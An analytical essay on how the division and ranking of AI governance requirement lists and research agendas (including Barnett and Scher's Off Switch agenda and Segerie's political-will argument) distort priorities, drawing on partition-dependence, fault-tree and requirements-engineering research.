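Another branch covers algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that let developers get the same result from fewer chips. Researchers would need to find out how fast this progress is and whether it depends on access to chips for experiments. Cutting off that access might slow progress, or it might push developers to find more efficient methods. The item in this branch about which trade secrets matter most has a DEV tag because only the companies know their secrets.

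Later questions cover training that developers spread across several sites, whether satellites can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and how much of the world's computing power is in gaming chips. One item is to combine the earlier answers into a forecast. The last is to use everything above it to decide which clusters of chips to monitor.

A single star covers all of this, although the items require very different kinds of work. An analyst could probably estimate the share of gaming chips from sales data. A research group could work for years on whether a shortage of chips speeds up algorithmic progress. How much harm to prevent is largely a political choice, and most of the other answers depend on it. Two sub-questions also refer the reader to other starred questions, one on the cost of inference and one on forecasting what models will be able to do, which turns one priority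 into three.

Many of these questions are "one or two steps" from a well-scoped project, and the branch also shows what those steps can involve. A researcher studying the effect of a chip shortage would first have to choose a measure of progress and a group of developers to compare. To say which activities are dangerous, somebody must decide what level of harm counts and then set a test for each activity.

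### How the order gets lost

Barnett and Scher estimate that the starred questions and their sub-questions make up about 40 per cent of the projects. That is about 160 items, which is too many to help a reader decide where to start.

A list of 400 items contains 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 pairs that a reader might compare, while a list of four contains six. If every starred item is more valuable than every unstarred one, the stars show the order of 160 × 240 = 38,400 of the 79,800 pairs, or 48 per cent. That is close to the most that any yes-or-no mark can achieve, which comes from marking half the list. The real stars probably order fewer pairs, because a sub-question can sit under a star without being especially important itself. Starring only four items would order just 1,584 pairs, but it would be much more useful to someone choosing a first project.

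Ranking the list doesn't require comparing every pair. At a minute each, all 79,800 comparisons would take one person about 33 working weeks, but an efficient sorting method needs only about 2,900, or a little over a week. A knockout tournament finds a single winner in 399. Both methods work only if the judgements are reliable, since one bad comparison can eliminate the best item in the first round of a tournament.

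A ranking also depends on which future the reader expects. Suppose the design of the Off Switch is worth 10 points if governments are moving towards a halt and 2 if they keep a light touch, while a way to reduce racing between American companies is worth 1 point in the first case and 5 in the second. Someone who gives a halt more than a 25 per cent chance should put the design first, and someone who gives it less should put racing first. Two readers could therefore agree on all four scores and still disagree about the order. A good design might also make a halt more likely, which complicates the ranking further.

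Differences in expertise may also distort the ranking. Barnett and Scher wrote that many questions about the institutions a halt would need are important, but that they gave only a high-level overview because this was not their area of expertise. Their questions about computing power go several levels deeper. A reader who judges importance by the number of lines would therefore underrate institutions. Researchers who pick from the agenda may add a similar bias. Karnofsky encouraged people to choose by skill, which does little harm when any item on a list would help, but can leave the least popular step undone when every item is needed.

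The evidence for these four explanations is uneven:

| Explanation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The stars cover too much | Observed | Barnett and Scher's figure of about 40 per cent |
| There are too many pairs to compare | Inferred | The count is arithmetic, but its effect on readers is a guess |
| Value depends on the future | Partly observed | The marks differ between futures; the change in order is an inference |
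| Researchers choose by skill | Inferred | The authors' coverage follows their expertise, which is weak evidence about their readers |

MIRI itself has since published a much coarser version, a *Summary* of the agenda written in April 2026 for a less technical audience. The *Summary* keeps the four futures and refers readers to the full text for the questions. Its short recommendation is to halt, or to build the off switch first if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

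### Whether length itself is to blame

A simple model suggests that 400 items are too many to rank only when the ratings are very poor.

Suppose the true values of the items on a list follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is the true value plus a random error, also normally distributed. A panel has time for 400 ratings and spreads them evenly over the items, so each item gets one rating if the list has 400 items and 100 ratings if it has four. The panel then works on the item with the highest average rating.

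Let *n* be the number of items and *e* the standard deviation of the error in one rating. Each item gets 400/*n* ratings, so the variance of the error in its average is *e*²*n*/400. The average ratings therefore have a variance of 1 + *e*²*n*/400, made up of real differences and luck. If *m* is the average value of the highest of *n* draws from the bell curve, the true value of the top-rated item is on average:

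*m* ÷ √(1 + *e*²*n*/400)

For four items *m* is about 1.03, and for 400 it is about 2.97.

| Error in one rating | True value of the top-rated of 400 | True value of the top-rated of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.97 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

With an error of 1, the long list gives a result twice as good, even though each of its items gets only one rating. The best of 400 items is so much better than the best of four that the panel can miss it, choose a runner-up, and still do better. With an error of 4, the advantage disappears because the winner is chosen mostly by luck. Its rating is about 12 on average, although its true value is only about 0.7.

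The two lists perform equally well when the error is about 2.8, where the correlation between a single rating and the true value is only about one third. The long list therefore does better unless the ratings contain very little information. It is unclear whether experts' ratings on AI governance are more accurate than that, because nobody can observe the true value of a research question. Surveys in which experts rank whole research areas measure how much the experts agree, not whether they are right.

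In the same model, if 40 per cent of a list is starred with perfect accuracy and a researcher picks a starred item at random, its average value is about 0.97, close to the value of the best item on a four-item list. If only the top four items were starred, a random pick from them would average about 2.6. Most of the loss therefore comes from starring too many items, and starring fewer would recover much of it without deleting any questions.

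All these figures assume that the values in both lists have the same spread, which favours the short list. If each of the four broad items were the average of 100 unrelated questions, good and bad questions would largely cancel out. The four items would then have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the best would be worth only about 0.1. Real questions under one heading usually have something in common, so the true spread is probably somewhere between these two cases. The model also assumes that dividing the list does not change how people rate the items, but psychologists have found that it can, an effect called partition dependence.

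Averaging more ratings per item would make the ranking of a long list more accurate. If 272 experts, the number in one Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds), each rated all 400 items, averaging would shrink an error of 4 to about 0.24. But that would take 108,800 ratings, and it works only if the experts' mistakes are independent, because averaging can't remove a mistake they all share. More ratings also wouldn't add an action that is missing from the list.

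### The argument that political will is scarcer than research

Charbel-Raphael Segerie, executive director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), thinks the field has made a mistake of this kind. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Segerie argued that people already know enough to reduce the danger considerably, but that governments and companies are not acting on that knowledge. If that is right, the most important requirement may be for somebody to talk to ministers repeatedly, which is easy to leave out of a list of research questions.

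Segerie uses "political will" to mean the attitudes of the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over AI policy, plus their advisers and the journalists they read. Each person moves through four levels: knowing that serious people see a big problem, being convinced of it, working on it, and pressing for safety even at some personal sacrifice. Segerie estimates that most of these people have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, but Segerie counted only about three at the highest level.

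The field's staffing is far from what this diagnosis calls for. Segerie cites an estimate that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. One reason is that persuasion takes repetition. In one study of doorstep canvassing, ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, so a single half-hour meeting with a busy official is unlikely to achieve much.

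Segerie's evidence that good ideas are going unused comes from SaferAI, an organisation that scores how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59 per cent. This 24-point gap supports the argument, because companies could close it without inventing anything new. But another 41 points lie beyond what any company does now, and it is unclear from the scores alone whether gaining them would take research or only more effort.

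Segerie also relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt originally put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent with roughly today's level of effort and about 7 per cent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. The second figure later rose to about 19 per cent, so the agreement and slowdown would still cut the risk by more than half. Greenblatt commented that the benefit depends heavily on how well people carry out the agreement, and Segerie replied that this too depends largely on political will. It surely also depends on whether someone has worked out how to do the job, so the whole drop from 45 to 19 per cent can't be credited to will alone.

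Another piece of evidence changed after publication. Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then had an AI model check every submission for the idea instead of the word, and it found concerns about loss of control or something similar in 108, about 7 per cent. Segerie accepted that the search had been too narrow, reread the submissions most likely to be relevant, and counted about nine that discussed human extinction or disempowerment. The revised figures still show that submissions rarely mention the most serious risks, though the original search made such mentions look even rarer than they were.

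Segerie disclosed an interest, since CeSIA does the kind of work the essay recommends funding. The essay also recommends research, including studies of what persuades officials, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and anything that might prove its argument wrong.

Barnett and Scher's agenda does include political will. One of their starred questions is how to build a common understanding of AI risks and persuade different parties to support the Off Switch. They called getting this support the most difficult hurdle to building one. Some items under the question are plainly actions, such as building harmless demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and communicating with key decision makers. But in the table of starred questions, this hurdle is one row among 18, with nothing to distinguish it from the cost of inference. If Segerie is right, poor ranking is a bigger problem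 for the agenda than a missing item.

### Actions that depend on an answer

The main reply to Segerie is that some actions can't be designed until someone answers a question first. For example, a government may favor a treaty but refuse to sign it because it can't tell whether the other side would cheat.

Segerie responds that basic ways of checking are good enough to start with. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives this some support, concluding that inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, though others would need more. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of verification methods considers how one country could let another test its model without giving the model away, and how the tester could be sure it wasn't secretly given a weaker one. Simple versions of the necessary techniques will probably be available soon, but existing AI chips may not be secure enough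 against a well-resourced state. MIRI therefore recommends starting the research before anyone urgently needs the results. It adds that evaluators would still struggle to measure what the most advanced models can do, even with perfect security.

Research may also create political will. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an essay on the blog nacicankaya, argues that people see an AI arms race as inevitable partly because they lack robust ways to verify an agreement. If so, working verification equipment could change what politicians consider possible, though the essay reports no clear consensus on how much.

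Even advocacy depends on research. A professional policy advocate who agreed with most of Segerie's case described a Social Change Lab experiment, with about 3,500 participants, that tested how descriptions of 11 harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. Job losses were the harm people most often raised unprompted, but reading about them was among the least effective ways to get people to act. Reading about AI-enabled warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. An advocate who kept repeating the most obvious message, job losses, would have put a lot of effort into one of the least effective.

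Negotiators, however, do not always need every answer before they act. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, includes numerical limits that it describes as guesses in need of further study. It also notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries with enough political will can therefore agree on a treaty's text before settling the technical details, but inspectors need a method that works before they can enforce it.

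Scher treats political will and a workable design as both necessary. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, Scher acknowledged that some verification methods may not be feasible and that the plan needs political will. When a plan needs every part, effort usually helps most on the part that is furthest behind. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that enough political will appears and, independently, a 60 per cent chance that a workable design is ready. The chance of having both is 6 per cent. Raising the chance of enough political will by ten percentage points would double that to 12 per cent, while raising the chance of a workable design by ten points would increase it only to 7 per cent. On those numbers, Segerie is right to put the next unit of effort into political will, provided that both increases take the same effort.

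Timing can reverse the answer, because if will could appear suddenly after a disaster, a design that takes five years has to be under way already. One commenter made this point to Segerie, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that plans become useful once a crisis has changed what is politically possible. Segerie partly agreed, but argued that in a crisis governments pick up the plans of people they already trust. The essay also borrows the activist Holly Elmore's point that a warning event changes minds only if, among other things, it suggests an obvious next action. Somebody has to design that action beforehand. Few people seem to be doing so. In the discussion of *Our current big stupid*, an online essay on the lack of preparation for wider agreement about AI, one participant said that much of the AI governance community concentrates on what is politically acceptable now.

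To choose between the two kinds of work, a funder would need to know which designs take years and which could be ready in weeks. Barnett and Scher's agenda includes a nearly identical question about which components of an Off Switch people must develop well in advance and which they could put in place at short notice. It is the sixth sub-question under the design of the Off Switch, and it has no star of its own.

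## How splitting or merging items changes judgement

Barnett and Scher ask which Off Switch components need an early start. If they had listed this question as a separate item, readers would have compared it directly with the rest of the agenda, and some would probably have put it near the top, even though its content would have been the same. Dividing a list differently can change the order of priorities, either by changing the result of a calculation or by changing what people notice and how they allocate their attention.

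### A ranking that changes with the division

Grant-makers often compare problems by their importance, the resources people already spend on them, and how easy it is to make progress. Importance here means how much better the outcome would be if somebody solved the whole problem. The calculation is:

gain from one more unit of resources ≈ importance × ease of progress ÷ resources already spent

If progress is equally easy on every item, an item's rank depends only on its ratio of importance to resources. Suppose item X has importance 60 and resources 30, while item Y has importance 30 and resources 10. Y ranks first because its ratio is 3 and X's is 2. An author then splits X into A and B without changing the totals.

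| Item | Importance | Resources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, before the split | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Y | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| A, one part of X | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| B, the other part of X | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

A funder who preferred Y to X now prefers A to Y and puts B last, even though nobody has spent anything or finished any work in the meantime.

X's ratio is the average of its parts' ratios, weighted by their resources: (10 × 5 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 30 = 2. An average can't exceed all the values in it, so at least one part of a divided item always ranks as high as the whole, and usually one ranks higher and another lower. Narrow items will therefore tend to take both the top and the bottom places on a list that mixes broad and narrow ones. IFP's recommendations include both a single agency's budget and the country's electricity supply, so ranking them by this ratio would partly mean ranking them by breadth.

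Merging has the opposite effect. If an author put Y and B under one heading, the combined item would have importance 40 and resources 30, a ratio of about 1.3. Y would still be a better use of money than X, but a reader of the list would conclude that X was better.

The split is useful in this example because it shows that most of X's money is going to its less important part. The ratio of 2 is still right for a donor who can only give to X as a whole and whose money will be split as it is now, a third to A and two-thirds to B. The ratio of 5 is right for a donor who can pay for A directly. A legislature setting an agency's total budget and a researcher choosing a project may therefore need to divide the same subject differently.

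### Where the ratio misleads

Dividing by resources assumes that returns diminish so that each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Adding ten units to a problem that has ten would achieve as much as adding 100 to a problem that has 100. On that assumption, moving 15 units from B to A would require no new money and achieve about three-quarters as much as doubling X's budget.

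Many fields probably do behave roughly like this, since people tend to do the easiest and most valuable work first. But some steps produce nothing until they reach a minimum size. A tenth of the money for a verifiable data centre does not buy a tenth of the verification. A tiny budget gives such a step a high ratio, but it also means that the next unit of spending will achieve very little.

The split also assumed that the importance of A and B adds up to the importance of X. That assumption doesn't hold if both are necessary, as a danger threshold and a test for it are. Either alone is worth nothing and the pair is worth 60, so there is no good reason to give one of them 50 and the other 10. Scoring both at 60, because losing either part loses all 60 points, would make the ratios 6 for A and 3 for B, but it would count the same 60 points twice.

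When both parts are necessary, a funder should compare Y with A and B together, then decide separately how to divide any money between A and B. That division depends on how far along each part is, which the table does not record. If A is nearly finished and B has hardly begun, the next unit of money should probably go to B, even though it is last in the table.

Almost any item will also seem to contain a neglected part if someone cuts it finely enough. Suppose B, the worst item in the table, is split into ten pieces with an importance of 1 each. If nine of the pieces share 19.9 units of resources, the tenth has only 0.1, and its ratio of 10 is twice A's. That piece might be a real gap, or it might have so few resources because everyone who works on B looked at it and judged it hopeless, in which case the assumption of equal ease is wrong. Even a real gap would be small, because another 0.23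 units would lower its ratio to Y's 3, whereas A could absorb almost 7 more units before its ratio fell that far.

A cruder mistake is to divide the resources but not the importance. If someone cuts X into 30 equal pieces, each has importance 2 and resources 1, so the ratio is still 2. But people often argue that a problem is vital and that only one person is working on some part of it. That compares X's full importance of 60 with one unit of resources, which gives a ratio of 60. In such arguments, much of the apparent neglect comes from how finely the list is divided. If the 202.5 full-time American governance researchers in Segerie's estimate spread themselves evenly over 400 questions, each question would get about half a person and sound neglected.

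### What people overlook when a branch is missing

A careful reader can correct these errors by hand, but it is harder to correct for items the list's author left out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The complete diagram had six main branches and a seventh for all other problems.

The same researchers described the experiment again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They asked college students to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Of these students, 93 saw the full diagram, and groups of 29 and 26 each saw a version with three branches removed.

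| Branch | Full diagram | Without starting system, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
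| Correct figure for "all other" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The "correct" figures assume that students who saw a shortened diagram should have moved the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems". They moved about 6 of the 39 points in the first shortened version and about 15 of the 53 in the second, and gave the rest to the branches they could see. The instructions had warned them that the categories probably did not cover every possibility, so a note that a list is incomplete may not help much.

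A second study had the same result. It also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did better than the students but still gave far too few points to the problems left off the diagram. The 16 who saw the first shortened diagram gave "all other problems" 21.5 points, while the answers of 13 others who saw the full diagram implied it should get 44.1. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students only 16 per cent, though both comparisons rest on small groups.

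If readers of requirement lists behave the same way, they will not notice that an item is missing and will give its share of attention to the items that are present. A short list may also make the whole transition look easier than it is.

In *Fault Trees*, people also judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. Adding detail to a branch without dividing it made little difference. So adding sub-points under "information security" will probably change readers' priorities less than splitting it into two headings.

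### Why the missing share goes astray

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may think of a cause but be unsure which category it belongs to, and so count it under a branch they can see. Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the diagram's cover story was and watched people come up with their own causes and sort causes into categories. Failure to think of the causes was a widespread problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse. Trust in the diagram explained none of the effect.

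Both confirmed causes are likely to affect requirement lists. Few people can name the steps between a danger threshold and an enforceable ban without help, and an item such as "standards and monitoring" is so vague that almost any step they do think of seems to fit under it. Narrower items should reduce the vagueness, but they remind readers of a step only if the author thought to include it, and even a list of 400 questions can leave one out.

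### Listing the parts of a task

Dividing a requirement can also change how much work people expect it to take. People often underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks overran, an error called the planning fallacy. Kruger and Evans (2004) suspected that people don't naturally think through a task's parts in enough detail. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes a test in which Kruger and Evans asked participants to predict how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Some participants first listed everyone they planned to buy for, and they gave longer estimates overall.

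Hadjichristidis and colleagues then found that the effect depends on which parts people have in mind. They asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. The average estimate was 8.5 minutes when the question named no parts, 6.2 when it mentioned italics and boldface, and 12.7 when it mentioned special phonetic characters. The clearest differences were between the group that read about italics and each of the other two.

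The position of a part in the sequence mattered too. In another experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date. Those who read about taking off their running clothes, the first step, estimated 74 minutes, compared with 49 minutes for those who read about putting on the clothes they had chosen, the last step. The researchers think people imagine the activities after the named part more fully than those before it. When 125 other students read about parts that people usually think of anyway, such as taking a shower, the estimates did not differ reliably.

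By analogy, a reader may expect verification to be quick if it is described as "verification, including counting declared chips" and slow if it is described as "verification, including finding hidden data centres", even though both descriptions are accurate.

Itemizing an estimate does not always improve it. In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict their spending, either before or after listing their expected expenses, and later asked what they had actually spent. The figures are average amounts in dollars.

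| Period or event | Predicted, no list first | Actual | Predicted, list first | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week, first study | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| Weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| Holiday | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| Week, final study | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| Single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

For a week, people spent much more than they had predicted, and making a list corrected the error. For a weekend, a holiday or a single event, predictions made without a list were closer, and the list made people predict too much. The list also didn't help identify who would spend more than others. In the first study, the correlation between predicted and actual spending was 0.77 without the list and 0.58 with it, and participants bought only about half of what they had listed.

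Other attempts to improve predictions by dividing tasks have had mixed results. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) cites two studies from 1997 in which similar methods did not work. Huang (2021) found no reduction in the planning fallacy among online workers who divided up a to-do list. Carney (2023) found that dividing a task lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance. In five studies, Moher (*Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*) found that dividing a task changed people's estimates less when the task was far in the future, so it may help less with requirements that will take years to meet.

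The direction of planning may also matter. Wiese and colleagues ran four experiments in which some participants planned backwards from the finished task. In the first, 232 students planned an afternoon of getting ready for a date. Across the experiments, people who planned backwards predicted that they would finish later. The fourth experiment also tracked when people actually finished, and the predictions of those who planned backwards were less optimistic. This gives some support to authors who work backwards from a good outcome, although the tasks were everyday ones.

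Division can also make work look easier. Xiao (2025), in *Essays on the Consumer Journey of Goal Planning and Goal Pursuit*, describes ten studies, carried out with Joy Lu, in which people planned to do more of a task when they saw it divided into types. For example, someone might plan three gym visits in a week, but six after thinking separately about weights, cardio and classes. The same amount of work seemed to take less effort once divided, and people were more likely to choose tasks presented this way, although they did not do more in practice.

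Xiao's results are compatible with those of Kruger and Evans because the tasks differ. Listing the steps of a fixed job reminds people of work they had forgotten, while dividing an open-ended activity into kinds leads them to plan a little of each. Requirement lists contain both types of task. For example, reaching a treaty is a fixed job, but "alignment research" is open-ended, and a funder who sees it divided into eight areas may commit to more than the field can deliver.

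### The pull towards an even split

People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to give each one the same chance, so their answer depends on how many possibilities they think there are. This effect is called partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) showed it with small changes of wording. When people are asked how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week, they naturally think of two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, which suggests one half. When they are asked how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they think of seven days, which suggests one seventh.

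The effect remains when people have some real information. In another of their studies, participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40 per cent when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23 per cent when it suggested one possibility for each candidate. Fox and Clemen (2005), among others, developed this work further, including by examining how expertise and confidence influence the effect. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the effect persisted when people gave a range instead of a single number.

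The best check on the original findings is *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman's replication with 603 Americans. They published their plan before collecting the data. Most of the effects on judgement appeared again, including the one with the job candidate, though they were weaker. The exceptions were one of the original questions and the study of choices. In the 2003 version of that study, 23 per cent of participants took a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11 per cent when it suggested more. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for that difference, so changing what people believe may not change what they do.

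Related experiments tested how people share things out, which is closer to what funders do. Participants who chose sweets from several bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls, so the grouping affected what they took. One later team failed to reproduce this result and another succeeded. Ding and Feldman also cite a study of experienced recruiters. When applications were grouped by a trait such as nationality or university, the recruiters chose candidates who varied more on that trait.

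A simple model illustrates how large the effect could be for a list of requirements. Suppose a reader's allocation falls halfway between what they think each item deserves and an even split. They think standards and monitoring deserve 40 per cent of all effort and the other three items in Karnofsky's playbook deserve 20 per cent each.

| Version of the list | Standards and monitoring | Each other item |
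|---|---|---|
| Considered opinion | 40% | 20% |
| Four items | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Ten items, with standards split into seven steps | 55% | 15% |

This example assumes that a reader's considered opinion gives standards 40 per cent, and that their answer falls halfway between that figure and an even split across the items. With four items, one of them about standards, an even split gives standards 25 per cent, so the reader answers 32.5. With ten items, seven of them about standards, an even split gives standards 70 per cent, so the reader answers 55. A weaker pull towards the even split would produce a smaller change in the same direction.

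### Objectives that gain weight when divided

Partition dependence concerns probabilities, but decision analysts have found a similar effect in the weights people give to objectives. Analysts often ask people for these weights, then use them to compare options. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which participants weighted three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened with several methods of measuring weights, though somewhat less with those that inferred the weights from judgements of whole options.

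One explanation is that people begin with equal weights and do not adjust them enough. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds a model on this idea. In the same study, employees of an electric utility weighed economic and environmental attributes of plans to expand the power system, once in a flat list and once in a list with levels, and their answers were consistent with the explanation. Because they were judging matters close to their own work, the result is more relevant to policy than one about sweets.

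Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from the averages of large groups. Suppose everyone gives each of three objectives a third of the weight, and an analyst then divides one of them in two. If three people in four keep its total at a third and the fourth gives all four items equal weight, the average for the divided objective rises from 33 to 37.5 per cent, even though most of the group shows no bias. The shift still matters to an author who surveys many experts and publishes the average, but it is a weaker guide for one adviser who ranks a list alone.

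### From car batteries to AI policy

None of these participants was planning for the AI transition, and no published experiment appears to have given people the same AI requirements in coarse and fine versions. The case for a similar effect therefore relies on an analogy, which is stronger in some respects than in others.

The fault-tree result probably carries over to AI best. It appeared with professionals as well as students. It also depends on people failing to think of things, which should be more common with AI, whose failures nobody has fully catalogued, than with cars that won't start, which a mechanic has seen hundreds of times. Partition dependence may also be stronger for AI, since people lean on an even split when they know little. But people who write and fund AI policy spend weeks on questions that the participants answered in minutes, and they argue with colleagues who would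 divide the subject differently. The extra time and the arguments might both reduce the effect.

The experiments' standard of correctness applies less well to a list of requirements. The causes of a car's failure can add up to 100 per cent, so the researchers could calculate what "all other problems" should have received. Requirements overlap, and when all of them are needed, the whole outcome depends on each one, so their shares need not add up to 100 per cent. A reader who gives verification more weight after it is split into four sub-goals may be biased, or may have learned that verification is harder than it sounded, and the change in ranking alone isn't enough to tell which.

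An experiment on AI lists would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask some policy staff to divide 100 points among Karnofsky's four items, and others to divide them among the items in the ten-item version. A few weeks later, each group could do the same with the other version. Measuring the change in each person would answer Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's objection. A third group could see the four items with the seven steps printed underneath as detail, to test whether new headings matter more than extra text.

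Until someone runs it, an author can do a small version alone by ranking the items, splitting the broadest one and merging two of the narrowest, and then ranking the new list. Where the order changes, the author can look for the reason. If the split revealed a fact, such as that most of the money was going to B, the new order is probably better. If the author learned nothing new, the change came from how the list was divided.

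## Splitting requirements until each piece has an owner

Every way of dividing a list influences its readers, but an author still has to stop dividing somewhere. One rule is to split a requirement until a single actor could complete each piece. How finely the list is divided then depends on what existing people and organisations can do. Even a broad item can stay whole if one actor could complete all of it.

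### The rule in software engineering

The rule comes from requirements engineering, in which software engineers work out what a system has to do before they build it. Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain use it in a method called KAOS. The method starts from goals, which can be as broad as safe rail travel or as narrow as delivering an acceleration command on time. Its "agents" are the active parts of a system, including people, devices and software.

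*Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) describes two ways to divide a goal. In an AND-refinement, achieving all the subgoals is enough to achieve the parent goal, while in an OR-refinement, achieving any one of the alternatives is enough. An AND-refinement has to meet a higher standard than a list of items that are all needed, because such a list can leave out something that nobody thought of.

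Engineers keep refining goals until a single agent could be responsible for each one. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, added that the agent must be able to achieve its goal. Their example is reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing and should be available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot can't take on this goal because it can't observe whether the plane is on the runway. The engineers replace "moving on the runway" with "wheels turning" and write down the assumption that the two always occur together. The autopilot can't observe the wheels either, so they add a sensor that sends a signal when the wheels turn. The sensor is now responsible for the signal, and the autopilot for enabling reverse thrust when it receives one. Each piece has an agent that can complete it, but the original goal still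 depends on the assumption, which fails if the plane aquaplanes on a wet runway.

Letier and van Lamsweerde proved that an agent is unable to achieve a goal if, and only if, at least one of these is true:

- the agent can't observe something that the goal depends on;
- the agent can't control something that the goal requires it to control;
- what the agent must do now depends on what happens later;
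- events outside the agent's control could make the goal impossible;
- the goal has no deadline, so the agent could postpone it forever without ever definitely failing.

Letier and van Lamsweerde also excluded agents that can meet a goal only by doing more than it requires. Suppose a pump must run whenever the water in a mine is high. A controller that can't observe the water level could comply by never switching the pump off, but they would not assign it this goal. Similarly, a regulator that can't tell dangerous training runs from harmless ones could prevent the dangerous ones by banning both.

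### Parts that add up to the whole

Project managers follow a similar rule when they divide a project into a tree called a work breakdown structure, whose smallest parts are work packages. According to the Project Management Institute's *Work Breakdown Structure* (2026), each package should have a single point of responsibility. A manager should keep dividing until somebody can estimate, assign and track each package, and stop before the detail takes more work to manage than it is worth.

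The parts must also satisfy the 100% rule, which *Building high quality work breakdown structures* (Norman, Brotherton and colleagues, 2006) credits to Haugan (2002). At every level, the parts of an item must contain all of its work and nothing else. This includes the work of managing the project, which is easy to forget because it produces nothing the customer sees. The rule works best if the tree consists of things the project will deliver, because people could complete a list of activities, such as holding meetings and sending emails, without finishing the project.

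The 100% rule and the KAOS method catch different mistakes. The 100% rule compares the parts with an existing scope, so it can't reveal that the scope is too small. The work on the plane's sensor and autopilot could add up to 100% of the planned work, and the plane could still fail to slow down on a wet runway. In KAOS, a specification is complete only if engineers can prove that the goals follow from it and from known facts about the world. Nobody can prove that about a plan for the AI transition, but an author can at least write down its assumptions.

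### Incident reporting, split both ways

Suppose a list requires the AI industry to learn from its serious incidents. No single actor can meet that requirement as written. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that there is no shared definition of a reportable incident and that legal duties to report are concentrated in the EU. Only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible response or correction.

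The first division is an OR-refinement. Volunteers could collect incidents in public databases, as several groups already do, or the law could require developers to report to a regulator. The databases depend largely on voluntary reports and over-represent events that attract publicity, so suppose the author chooses the legal route and makes the goal more precise: after a serious incident, every developer whose systems have the same fault must correct it within 30 days. An AND-refinement might then look like this.

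| Step | Candidate | Could the candidate complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Define a serious incident | Regulator | Yes, within its own jurisdiction |
| Notice the incident | Developer | Yes, for systems it runs itself |
| Report it within three days | Developer | Yes, once it has noticed |
| Find the cause | Regulator | Only with access to the developer's records |
| Warn other developers | Regulator | Yes, if it may share the details |
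| Make every affected developer in the world correct the fault | None | No existing body has the authority |
| Check the corrections | Independent evaluator | Only with access to the corrected systems |

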